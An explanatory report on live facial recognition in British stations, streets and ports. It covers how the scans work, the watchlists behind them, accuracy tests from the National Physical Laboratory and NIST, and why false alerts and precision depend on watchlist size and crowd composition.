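# Mass face scanning in airports, stations and public places: effectiveness, consent and the security debate

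## What is mass face scanning, and where is it used?

Mass face scanning uses software to compare every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, a set of face images of people the operator wants to find. Police call the usual form live facial recognition. It checks faces as they appear on camera and alerts an officer to a match while the person is still nearby. British police use it on shopping streets, outside concerts and football grounds, in railway stations, and at ports and airports, and almost none of the people they scan are on a watchlist.

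British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, scheduled a scan at London Euston for Thursday 11 June 2026. During such a scan, a passenger crossing the concourse first passes a notice with a QR code and then a bright yellow mast with a camera on it. Anyone who objects can take another route. Those who continue enter what the police call the zone of recognition, the area where the camera can get a usable picture. Software finds each face, turns it into numbers and compares them with the numbers for everyone on that day's list. The software almost always finds no match and deletes the numbers. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, a nearby officer receives two pictures and decides whether to approach the passenger.

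### From face to alert

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) governs each of these steps. Before a scan begins, a superintendent or more senior officer must authorise it, though an inspector can do so in an emergency. Staff must build the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the scan.

The software first has to find faces in the video. Current systems need between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, so they can recognise people in only part of the camera's view, and those at the back may be too small or blurred. A typical two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people side by side. Police therefore look for places that narrow the flow of people, but if the space is too narrow, people bunch up and block each other's faces. Computing power is also limited, so when too many faces appear at once, the software may skip frames to catch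 up and miss someone the police are looking for.

The software computes a template from each usable face, a set of numbers that represents the face's features, and searches with that template instead of the photograph. Each algorithm has its own template format, so a force that changes algorithms has to recompute its watchlist templates from the original pictures. The railway force uses NeoFace M40, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC.

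The system then compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces what POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology, calls a similarity score, a number for how alike two templates are. In Ilford, east London, on 6 January 2026, cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces against a watchlist of 16,843, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That makes about 308 million comparisons in six hours, even if the software checked each face against the list only once.

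The system raises an alert only when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, set the threshold at 0.64 that day, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer alerts that name the wrong person but lets more sought people walk past. How often either mistake happens also depends on the algorithm, the crowd and the light.

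When the system raises an alert, it shows the camera and watchlist pictures to an operator and an "engagement officer", who would make any stop. In London the system blurs every unmatched face in the images that officers can view, as the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explained in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. On the railway the engagement officer makes the final decision, and must first consider whether the person's appearance, the lighting or the system itself could have caused the alert. The officer has little time to do this because the person is walking away.

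If the officer approaches the person, the alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. The officer may be in plain clothes but has to identify themselves as police, and will normally ask questions and make further checks. Refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime. The conversation usually settles whether the alert was true, meaning this is the person on the watchlist, or false, meaning it is someone else. Officers can also dismiss an alert as false from the pictures alone.

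The last step is deletion. The software immediately deletes the template of any passer-by who raises no alert. Templates that triggered an alert, and the watchlist, are deleted within 24 hours of the end of the scan, except for material that the police must keep by law or for a complaint. The ordinary video is kept for up to 31 days, and longer in some cases. British Transport Police stress that this footage is not biometric data, but it shows everyone who walked past, and face recognition software could compute templates from it later.

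### Why a passport gate is an easier problem

A passport gate uses the same kind of software for a simpler job. The traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the gate checks their face against one photograph. This is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives unlocking a smartphone as another example. A concourse camera does identification, or one-to-many comparison. The passer-by does not claim an identity, so the software has to search a whole list to find out whether they are on it.

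Honest travellers at an airport gate want the machine to recognise them, which also makes the scan more likely to succeed. They stop and look into the lens, under lighting that the airport controls, and can try again if the scan fails. People on a concourse look at their phones or the departure board and walk behind one another. Engineers call them non-cooperative subjects because they do not pose for the camera and may not notice it. Most of them are not hiding from anyone, but the few who are have good reason to keep their heads down.

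Mistakes at passport gates and on concourses also have different consequences. A traveller whom a gate wrongly rejects goes to a member of staff, but when a concourse camera misses a wanted man, nobody is alerted to the error. An impostor at a gate has to resemble one particular person, whereas a passer-by in Ilford could have been mistaken for any of 16,843 people. Good results at passport gates therefore don't show that face scanning will work as well on concourses.

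Live facial recognition also differs from retrospective search, in which police start with a picture of an unknown person, from CCTV, a phone or social media, and look for that person in an archive after the event. The software returns the most similar faces, and a trained operator judges them. British police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month against over 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026). French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the newsletter Crow's Nest. A passenger who walks round the yellow mast at Euston avoids the live scan, but ordinary CCTV could still supply a picture for a later search.

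Operator-initiated search is an in-between form in which an officer photographs someone face to face and checks the picture with a phone app. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Metropolitan Police have begun a six-month trial with a small number of trained staff.

British police call their live scanning overt. To British Transport Police, this means that the people affected can readily detect it, so the force uses notices, a mast and an advance listing on its website. Scanning can still count as overt when a passer-by is unaware of it, as when someone running for a train misses every sign. The force is wary of station-wide announcements because they might suggest that the whole station is under surveillance. POST adds that forces in England and Wales may skip public notice when a threat is critical and time-sensitive. Covert scanning hides the camera or its purpose from the people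 who pass it. The railway policy does not cover operations under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governs covert surveillance.

### Who is on the watchlist

The railway force's list includes people wanted by the courts and suspects wanted for questioning, in cases of serious crime, crimes with a victim, and domestic violence or violence against women and girls. It also includes people whom nobody is currently trying to arrest. Someone on bail, or under a court order such as a stalking protection order, can be listed if they live or offend in the area and either a condition lets police check on them or their presence at the station would be a breach. For events and to protect critical infrastructure, the force adds anyone convicted or cautioned under the terrorism acts. It left missing people off the list when its pilot began in February 2026, though other forces can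 include them.

The pictures are nearly always custody photographs, because the software works best with a full front view of the face, even lighting and a plain background. A CCTV still can be used only if a commander approves it and there is an imminent threat of serious harm.

*Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* reports that all four forces that responded to Liberty Investigates confirmed their watchlists include under-18s. South Wales Police had listed six children under 13, while the Metropolitan Police said they had listed none that young.

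British Transport Police say their watchlists typically have several hundred to a few thousand entries. They aim to keep each list as small as the operation allows, partly because a longer list produces more false alerts. Other forces use much longer lists. The figures below come from the London record, Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) and, for the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead, the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026).

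| Place | Date | Time running | Watchlist | Faces seen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Street, Ilford | 6 January 2026 | 6 h | 16,843 | 18,285 | Metropolitan Police |
| King Street, Hammersmith | 8 January 2026 | 6 h 14 min | 16,844 | 20,955 | Metropolitan Police |
| Manchester city centre | 29 December 2025 | 4 h 22 min | 8,684 | 34,400 | Greater Manchester Police |
| Manchester Airport | 14 January 2026 | 6 h 16 min | 9,169 | 12,113 | Greater Manchester Police |
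| Stockport station | 24 February 2026 | 3 h 3 min | 13,700 | 1,427 | Greater Manchester Police |
| Holyhead port | 10–12 November 2025 | 10 sailings | 1,942 | 2,038 | *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* |

London police appear to have used one citywide watchlist, updated for each deployment, at four locations over three days, rather than drawing up a separate list for each place. The lists for Ilford and Hammersmith, on opposite sides of the city, differed in length by one entry, and those for Harrow and Harlesden were within a dozen entries of them. At Stockport station, the watchlist had nearly ten times as many entries as the number of faces that passed the cameras.

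### Vans, lampposts, concourses and networks

Most people in Britain who have encountered live facial recognition have seen it used from a police van with cameras on the roof. When Wilding visited one in Hammersmith in March 2026, about ten uniformed officers stood around it. Ten vans went into service in August 2025, and in January 2026 the Home Office said it would buy 40 more and extend the technology to every regional force in England and Wales.

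In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts. Staff switched them on and monitored them remotely while officers waited in the street to make stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The force then planned to introduce live facial recognition in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Permanent cameras on Oxford Street were due in December. A lamppost camera takes the police less effort to start than a van does, but an officer must still be close enough to act on each alert.

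Face scanning at stations, ports and airports has mostly used temporary equipment. British Transport Police began scanning on mainline station concourses in London on 11 February 2026. On 11 August they moved to the Underground at Victoria and extended the pilot to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). At the port of Holyhead, one or two cameras scanned passengers from particular sailings. The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command plans more scanning at ports to find people who are in breach of deportation orders or wanted for immigration offences.

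A city can also add face recognition to the cameras it already has. Hammersmith and Fulham Council, in west London, has approved this for parts of its CCTV network. Moscow and many Chinese cities already run live face search on large public camera networks. Residents can at least learn where a van is scanning and when it stops. Scanning across a camera network has no such clear limits on place or time, and its operator can follow one person from camera to camera.

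### Present scale

Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, according to POST. Wilding found that British police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024 (POST gives 4.6 million for 2024). Statewatch counted 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. The railway pilot had scanned more than 500,000 faces by September, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). Most deployments are recent, with 463 of the 613 between 2015 and late September 2025 taking place in 2024 and 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025).

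These totals count passes through the zone rather than individual people. A commuter who crosses twice is counted twice, because the software deletes unmatched templates immediately and so cannot link the two scans to the same person.

Outside Britain, police in Western Australia scanned 900,000 faces during three months of a publicly announced trial of NEC's software, according to *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026). At that pace, they would scan 3.6 million faces a year in a state of about three million people, a far higher rate per head than in England and Wales, where some 60 million people live. Russia and China probably scan many more faces than either place, but neither country publishes deployment registers like Britain's that would allow a count.

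## How well can a camera recognise people who are not cooperating?

Police registers record how many faces a system scanned and how many alerts it raised, but not how many people on the watchlist it missed. Counting those misses requires a seeded test, in which volunteers whose photographs are on a special watchlist join the crowd. The hit rate is the share of the volunteers' passes by the camera that raise a correct alert. In two British tests on video of people walking down sunny shopping streets, NEC's software and Corsight's both had hit rates of about 89 per cent. With still photographs of the same volunteers, NEC's software made no mistakes.

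### Why true matches score lower in a crowd

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. With still photographs taken in good conditions, two pictures of the same person typically had a similarity score between 0.7 and 0.8. In nearly 4,000 searches against about 178,000 custody images, some 700 million comparisons, the highest score for two different people was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. With a threshold near that figure, the software can tell almost everyone apart in these conditions. Street cameras capture worse pictures of passers-by, so the scores of true matches fall towards the threshold or below it.

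A watchlist photograph normally shows the face from the front, so a turned or lowered head is harder to match even in a sharp picture. Part of the face looks smaller or is hidden, and the software computes a template that differs from the one on the list. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) studied this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*. They cautiously estimate that a person has to face the camera to within 15 degrees for about a second to be recognised.

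Cameras above head height are less likely to catch people facing them. When Grother and colleagues compared cameras at 2.44 and 1.83 metres beside a queue in a sports arena, the lower position cut one developer's miss rate from 63 to 43 per cent. NEC's algorithm, the most accurate on that footage, improved only from 15 to 13 per cent. In a mock-up of the passenger bridge that leads to an aircraft, the NEC algorithm missed 26 per cent of people who walked freely under a ceiling camera, but 10 per cent when a screen with sound and moving pictures caught their attention. Showing passengers a live picture of themselves worked less well, with 20 per cent missed, because people waved and pulled faces at it.

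A distant face takes up fewer pixels, movement blurs it, and video compression removes more detail. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested the effects of poor image quality in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They generated artificial faces and altered contrast, brightness, blur, head angle or resolution one at a time, in controlled steps. An open-source algorithm then searched for each face among 167 unaltered ones. It missed more matches as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches mostly became rarer, because degrading an image also reduces a face's chance resemblance to other people, but low contrast or too much brightness could produce many.

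Mansfield's results on the street were less reassuring. When the laboratory relaxed the settings so that the software accepted poorer images of faces, the hit rate rose, but some of the extra faces were more likely to match the wrong person. The length of the list may explain the difference, because an unclear image is far more likely to resemble somebody among 178,000 pictures than among 167.

Light matters most around the eyes. Mansfield's team took roughly 1,140 photographs of volunteers with a police-type phone, and only five scored below 0.653 when compared with an image of the same person. Reflections in glasses obscured the eyes in four of them, and the sun cast the eye sockets into shadow in the fifth. An officer with a phone can take another picture, whereas a fixed camera is limited to the frames it captures while the person walks through. It captures many, though, and may need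 only one good one.

In a crowd, the camera may not see a person's face. The hit rate for Mansfield's volunteers was 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the police cameras, compared with 91 per cent at quieter times. On the busiest day, the software recognised volunteers under 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of their passes and taller ones on 91 per cent, probably because other people's heads and shoulders hid the shorter volunteers' faces.

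Hats, sunglasses and masks hide part of the face. Some of the volunteers and many people around them wore sunhats and sunglasses. Mansfield excluded photographs with face masks and did not assess masked faces. The study also did not include anyone who was trying to avoid recognition. Grother called such people the hardest to identify, according to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*.

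Grother and colleagues warned that evasion can be completely effective, provided the person knows when cameras are present. When scanning is overt, people can learn this from signs and advance notices. Someone who reads them can put on a cap and look at the floor, but the same person would be unprepared for covert scanning. Seeded tests provide little evidence about either case, because the volunteers had no reason to hide.

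A poor or outdated watchlist photograph can also make people harder to recognise. Mansfield's volunteers posed for theirs within a day or two of walking past the cameras, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. NIST's tests of still images show that misses increase as people age, according to ID Tech Wire. At its default settings, the software rejected about 2,000 of the custody images supplied for Mansfield's list, including some that showed the face in profile. Additional views can help some algorithms more than others. When Grother and colleagues added two slightly turned portraits to each frontal one, a weaker algorithm left the right person out of its top ten candidates 10 per cent of the time instead of 19, while the best one improved by only one percentage point.

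### What a stricter threshold costs

A lower threshold would recover many weak matches, but it would also produce more false alerts, because the system compares each passer-by with thousands of pictures. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p* and the list holds *N* pictures, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* as long as the result is small. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts, while the hit rate hardly changes. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also rejects true matches whose scores are low because of street conditions.

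Mansfield measured both effects on the same footage. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 mingled with the crowd at five police scans, with three on Oxford Street and one at Piccadilly Circus in London, and one in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for film extras, and the under-18s came from the police cadets. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times and scanned a barcode after each pass so that the laboratory knew exactly when they had been in view.

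The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through NEC's NeoFace V4 software. To count misses, it searched a list that contained the volunteers' portraits along with the 178,000 custody images. To count false alerts, it removed the volunteers' portraits, so any alert for a volunteer had to be wrong. At the time, police had never used a list even a tenth as long, but a short list would have produced too few false alerts to study.

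The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeated the test with Corsight's software, using the same 2022 footage, 401 of the volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. The two companies use different scales for their scores, so a score of 0.60 on one is not equivalent to 60 on the other.

| Software | Threshold | Hit rate | False alert rate, full list |
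|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| NEC NeoFace V4, relaxed face detection | 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.64 | 79% | 0 |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 45 | 94% | 1.20% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 50 | 92% | 0.52% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 55 | 89% | 0.17% |
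| Corsight Apollo 4 | 60 | 87% | 0.05% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 63 | 83% | 0 |

Raising Corsight's threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alerts but added about 430 misses. The test gave equal weight to passes by people on the list and passes by people who were not, which makes this trade-off look worse than it would be in practice. In a real crowd almost nobody is on the list, so false alerts matter much more.

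The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 for their Ilford scan. At that threshold, Mansfield's volunteers raised no false alerts, even against a watchlist about ten times as long as Ilford's, but the system recognised them only 79 per cent of the time. Relaxing the face detection might raise that rate by a few percentage points, and the force may have better software by now. Still, 79 per cent is a better guide to the Ilford scan than the 89 per cent in the study's summary, which applies to a threshold of 0.60.

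On their full lists of pictures, which were nearly the same length, Corsight's false alert rate was little more than half of NEC's at the same hit rate. The official rates are closer, at about 1 in 6,000 for NEC in Mansfield's summary and 1 in 5,700 in the Corsight report, because the NEC figure is for a list of 10,000 pictures and the Corsight figure is for one of 18,000. The full-list comparison is shaky, since it rests on seven false alerts involving three volunteers for Corsight and twelve involving seven for NEC. At lower thresholds there were enough false alerts to show that they fell disproportionately on Black volunteers.

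Some misses had little to do with the threshold. When the laboratory lowered the threshold for Corsight's software to 40, nearly 3 per cent of passes by unlisted people raised a false alert, yet the software still missed almost 5 per cent of passes by listed people. In most of these misses, the camera probably never got a usable view of the face.

Other misses depended on the product. NEC's software recognised the volunteers on 90 per cent of passes in the Oxford Street footage from 7 July, and Corsight's on 84 per cent. At Piccadilly Circus three weeks later, Corsight's recognised them on 93 per cent of passes and NEC's on 89 per cent. Two systems with the same average can evidently miss different people, so a force that changes supplier can't assume its old test results still apply.

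Conditions in both tests favoured the software in some ways. All five days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at a phone or walk in one large group. However, the saved NEC video had visible compression flaws that a live feed would not have had. The results in Cardiff also depended heavily on the equipment. The cameras failed in 33-degree heat, and staff put in a single replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in its video were smaller and less frontal, and the hit rate dropped until the laboratory changed the detection settings and ran the footage again. Police with only the live scan could easily have missed the problem, because fewer hits would look the same as a day when few wanted people came past.

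### Where the figure of 99 per cent comes from

Companies that sell face recognition often cite NIST's continuing one-to-many test, in which developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on its own collections of images. In one round, Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in a mugshot category of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million identities, and in matching visa photographs to pictures taken at the border. It reported over 40 per cent fewer errors in the border matching than with its 2025 entry, but the announcement did not include the number of errors that remained.

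These tests use still pictures, most of them posed. According to NIST, the main set in the 2019 edition held 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, with much smaller sets of side views, webcam images and press or amateur photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists the later categories, which include mugshots against webcam pictures and visa photographs against pictures from kiosks. None of the tests uses footage of people walking across a concourse. NIST explained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that the low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people with an attendant present, and that accuracy would decline in other conditions.

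Mansfield's study allows a direct comparison of still photographs and street video, because it used the same people, software and custody images for both. With still photographs, including selfies, the software put the right person first in every search. Those searches had no threshold, which made them easier than a live scan. But Mansfield also calculated that a strict threshold of 0.66 would have lost only five of the phone photographs, giving a hit rate of more than 99.5 per cent, with no false matches apart from the twins. In the street video, a slightly more lenient threshold of 0.64 gave a hit rate of 79 per cent. The threshold rejects few good pictures, so most of the 20-point difference is due to the change from still photographs to street video.

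The photographers also retook pictures that were blurred or in which the volunteer had blinked. A percentage from such a test therefore applies only to faces that have already been photographed properly, and getting a proper photograph is most of the difficulty on a concourse.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) has since used the 2022 material to test the Idemia algorithm chosen for the Home Office's new matching service. The tests mainly covered retrospective search, so the results should not be read as hit rates for live scanning.

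### How far the gap has narrowed

The best record of progress is a set of videos that NIST has used twice. For the 2017 report, 16 companies submitted 36 algorithms at the end of 2015. Grother and colleagues ran them on footage of people who were mostly oblivious to the cameras, including about 20 hours from ceiling cameras in a transport terminus. They set the threshold to allow just ten false alerts in that time. The best algorithm missed 20 per cent of the actors who walked through when the watchlist held 480 people, and 35 per cent when it held 48,000. Without a threshold, when the right person only had to come first on a list for a human to check, the miss rate with the larger watchlist fell to 26 per cent.

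The choice of product made the biggest difference. On professional ceiling cameras, miss rates ranged from 20 to over 90 per cent, even among products from experienced developers.

In 2024 NIST ran newer algorithms on the same scenes. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best miss rates from the two rounds.

| Scene | People on the list | False alerts allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
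|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, some old cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television and press video | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The footage had not changed, so the improvement came from the software. On the concourse it eliminated six of every seven misses. Television and press video remained much harder, even with a short watchlist, because the celebrities in it often turn far away from the camera and their reference pictures are also unposed. Even the best algorithms can evidently still fail when a steep head angle is combined with a poor watchlist photograph.

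British results have improved too. In the Metropolitan Police's trials of 2016 to 2019, an earlier version of the NEC software recognised about 72 per cent of volunteers and gave one false alert for every 1,000 people, using watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 pictures. In Mansfield's results at a threshold of 0.60, the hit rate was higher, at 89 per cent, and the implied false alert rate for a list of that length was roughly 1 in 20,000.

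Processing time may partly explain why Corsight's 2026 result on London streets was not closer to the 5 per cent miss rate on NIST's concourse. Hom and colleagues gave the algorithms up to 1.5 seconds to process each person in each frame, whereas live software has to keep up with the video. Mansfield found that this limited how many difficult faces the police servers could handle. NIST's figure also comes from the best of 31 algorithms, which police forces may not have, and from only 50 actors, so a few people who were hard to recognise could have changed it noticeably. The British figures are the safer guide to how a well-run scan would perform in daylight.

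Distance has become less of an obstacle. When people cooperated, the algorithms in the 2024 test could recognise faces through a long lens at 300 metres, even in heat haze, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The longer range matters more for covert scanning than for a conspicuous camera on a yellow mast, since few people would notice a lens 300 metres away.

Software can't recognise a face that the camera doesn't capture. In 2017, Grother and colleagues gave the example of a person in a peaked hat looking at a mobile phone.

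## How many false alarms should a crowd scan be expected to produce?

Suppose 100,000 people a day walk through a station, and police scan them against a list of 10,000 pictures with the software Mansfield tested. At Mansfield's estimate of one false alert for every 6,000 people, the system will wrongly pick out about 17 passengers a day. With the same software and settings, the share of alerts that are right depends mostly on how many wanted people use the station. If 20 do each day, about half of the alerts will be right. If one turns up every few weeks, nearly all of them will be wrong.

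### From one comparison to a whole list

A scan compares a passer-by's face with *N* pictures of other people on the list, and each picture has a chance *p* of wrongly matching. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of avoiding every false match is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of a false alert is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Daugman's *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* uses this formula to show how a system that works well at a gate can fail when it searches a list. If the system wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000, the chance of a false match is 18 per cent against a list of 200 people, 86 per cent against 2,000 and 99.995 per cent against 10,000. Staff at a passport gate might go months without seeing such an error, but practically every passenger on a concourse would set off a false alarm if checked against the list of 10,000.

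At rates as low as Mansfield's, the formula is approximately *N* × *p*, so wrongly flagging 1 person in 6,000 with 10,000 pictures implies about one error in 60 million comparisons. The same software would wrongly flag 1 person in 60,000 with 1,000 pictures and 1 in 600 with 100,000. At the station above, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pictures would produce roughly 2, 17 and 167 false alerts a day, respectively.

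Doubling either the number of people scanned or the size of the watchlist doubles the number of false alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises that the number of people scanned has a great effect on false alerts and that watchlist size affects them "to a lesser extent", a ranking the arithmetic doesn't support. Police also have more control over the watchlist than over the crowd.

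A longer list also includes more people to find. If the people police add are as likely to walk past the cameras as those already listed, true and false alerts rise by the same proportion, and the share of alerts that are correct stays the same. If the added people live at the other end of the country, police get more false alerts but almost no more true ones. The list of 13,700 people at Stockport station was therefore useful only to the extent that those people were likely to travel through Stockport.

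### Where the formula goes wrong

The calculation assumes that police keep the same threshold when the list grows. They can raise it instead, and *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* explains that a system that searches a large database must be stricter than one that checks a single identity. For iris recognition, a tiny adjustment is enough for a national database, but face recognition needs a larger one. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, the false alert rate halved with every 3.5-point increase in the threshold, so offsetting a tenfold longer list would take an increase of nearly 12 points. Starting from a threshold of 45, that would cut the hit rate from 94 per cent to between 88 and 89 per cent.

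The formula also treats every pair of faces as equally easy to confuse. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested this with an open-source algorithm and photographs of about 13,000 people. The algorithm confused two women almost four times as often as two men, and confused a man with a woman about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. The number of false alarms therefore depends on who is on the list as well as how long it is. When men made up 90 per cent of a large list, men had more false matches than women, even though the algorithm was much better at telling two men apart.

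Independence is the weakest assumption. Some people resemble several others on a list, or have faces that a particular algorithm handles badly. In the Corsight test, 27 of the 401 volunteers triggered all 48 false alerts at the lowest threshold in the laboratory's table. The 180,000 pictures also showed only about 116,000 people, so a volunteer who looked like one of them could match several pictures of that person.

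This clustering doesn't increase the expected number of false matches. The average per face is *N* × *p* whether or not the errors are independent, so the share of faces with at least one false match can't be higher than *N* × *p*. Drozdowski and colleagues did find that the theoretical model somewhat overestimated false matches. But clustering changes who triggers the alerts. A commuter who looks like a wanted man could set off the system several mornings in a row, while most other passengers never do.

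Estimates from volunteers can be far off for a real crowd. About 125,000 people walked past during the four London scans that Mansfield used, so a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean about 21 false alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which keeps a tally of the Metropolitan Police's results, lists only two for those days. The difference may be partly because the police watchlists had fewer than 10,000 pictures, and the threshold may also have been stricter. Mansfield's rate rests on only twelve false alerts, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

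A test of that size can't establish a very low rate either. Corsight's software raised no false alerts at a threshold of 63 in about 4,000 passes. After scaling to a list of 18,000, this result rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 13,000, and even that limit is optimistic because of clustering. Evidence for much lower rates has to come from real deployments. For example, POST gives a rate of 0.0003 per cent, or about 1 in 300,000, for London in 2024–25.

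### How often an alert is right

If *W* wanted people and *C* other people pass the cameras, a system with hit rate *h* and false alert rate *a* raises *hW* true alerts and *aC* false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then *hW* / (*hW* + *aC*).

The table applies this to the station with 100,000 faces a day, assuming that the system recognises 80 per cent of the wanted people. The highest false alert rate, 1 in 1,000, comes from the Metropolitan Police's early trials. The other two rates are Mansfield's estimate and the recent London figure.

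| False alert rate | Wanted people per day | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 49% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 20 | 16 | 0.3 | 98% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 every ten days | 0.08 | 0.3 | 19% |

The software in the last row is as good as in the row above, and it wrongly flags only one passenger every three days. But it finds a wanted person only once every twelve or thirteen days, so four out of five alerts are wrong. Even if the system never missed anyone, precision would rise only from 19 to 23 per cent.

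With an 80 per cent hit rate, half the alerts will be right at the worst of the three false alert rates if one in every 800 faces scanned belongs to a wanted person. At the middle rate the figure is one in 4,800, and at the best it is one in 240,000. Police can estimate roughly how common wanted people are at a given place before they scan there, and so judge whether most alerts are likely to be right.

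Two recent London pilots had similar false alert rates but very different precision. According to Statewatch, the lamppost cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces and raised one false alert. The Metropolitan Police reported more than 170 arrests, and if each followed a correct alert, precision was above 99 per cent. The railway pilot had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and raised one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its precision was therefore zero, though a single alert is very little evidence.

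### "98 per cent wrong" or "99.9 per cent right"?

The error rate of London's early face scans depended on whether false alerts were divided by all alerts or by all faces scanned, and both calculations were correct. Big Brother Watch counted two true alerts and 102 false ones in 2016 and 2017, so 98 per cent of the alerts were wrong. When the group published its criticism in 2018, ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* reported that more than nine in ten alerts were misidentifications. The police preferred to divide false alerts by everyone scanned, which by 2019 gave an error rate of 0.1 per cent, as Verdict explained.

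The police figure is the false alert rate, which is the chance that the system will pick out a passer-by by mistake. The campaigners' figure is the share of alerts that are wrong, or 100 per cent minus the precision. This is the chance that an officer responding to an alert is about to stop the wrong person. Even when the false alert rate is low, a large share of alerts can be wrong, because the rate is calculated over everyone scanned, and nearly all of them are not on the watchlist.

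Thomas Lumley, a statistician at the University of Auckland, pointed out in *Facial recognition* (2019) that, by the police's measure, not using the system at all would have an even lower error rate. A camera that is switched off produces no false alerts, so the false alert rate can't show that a scan is worth doing, though it does limit the harm the scan can cause.

Dividing false alarms by alerts has problems too, because the result depends on which alerts are counted. Researchers from the University of Essex observed trials in which the Metropolitan Police's system raised 42 alerts. Staff rejected 16 after looking only at the pictures, identity checks showed another 14 to be wrong, officers lost four people in the crowd, and eight alerts were correct. The widely reported figure of 81 per cent wrong counts all 42 alerts and treats the four lost people as errors. Of the 22 people whose identity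 officers checked, 64 per cent were the wrong person.

The Metropolitan Police told the BBC in 2018 that they did not count such alerts as false positives because officers made further checks, according to The Washington Times (2018). That defence is weak because, although a check can prevent a wrongful arrest, in the Essex trials it often meant stopping an innocent person and asking for identification.

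Old totals can also mislead. In May 2023, Big Brother Watch put the share of false alerts since 2016 at 85 per cent, or 150 out of 175. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival alone produced 95 of those 150. The group's table lists 16 true alerts and three false ones for scans from January 2022 onwards, so by May 2023 the total mainly reflected software that the police had stopped using.

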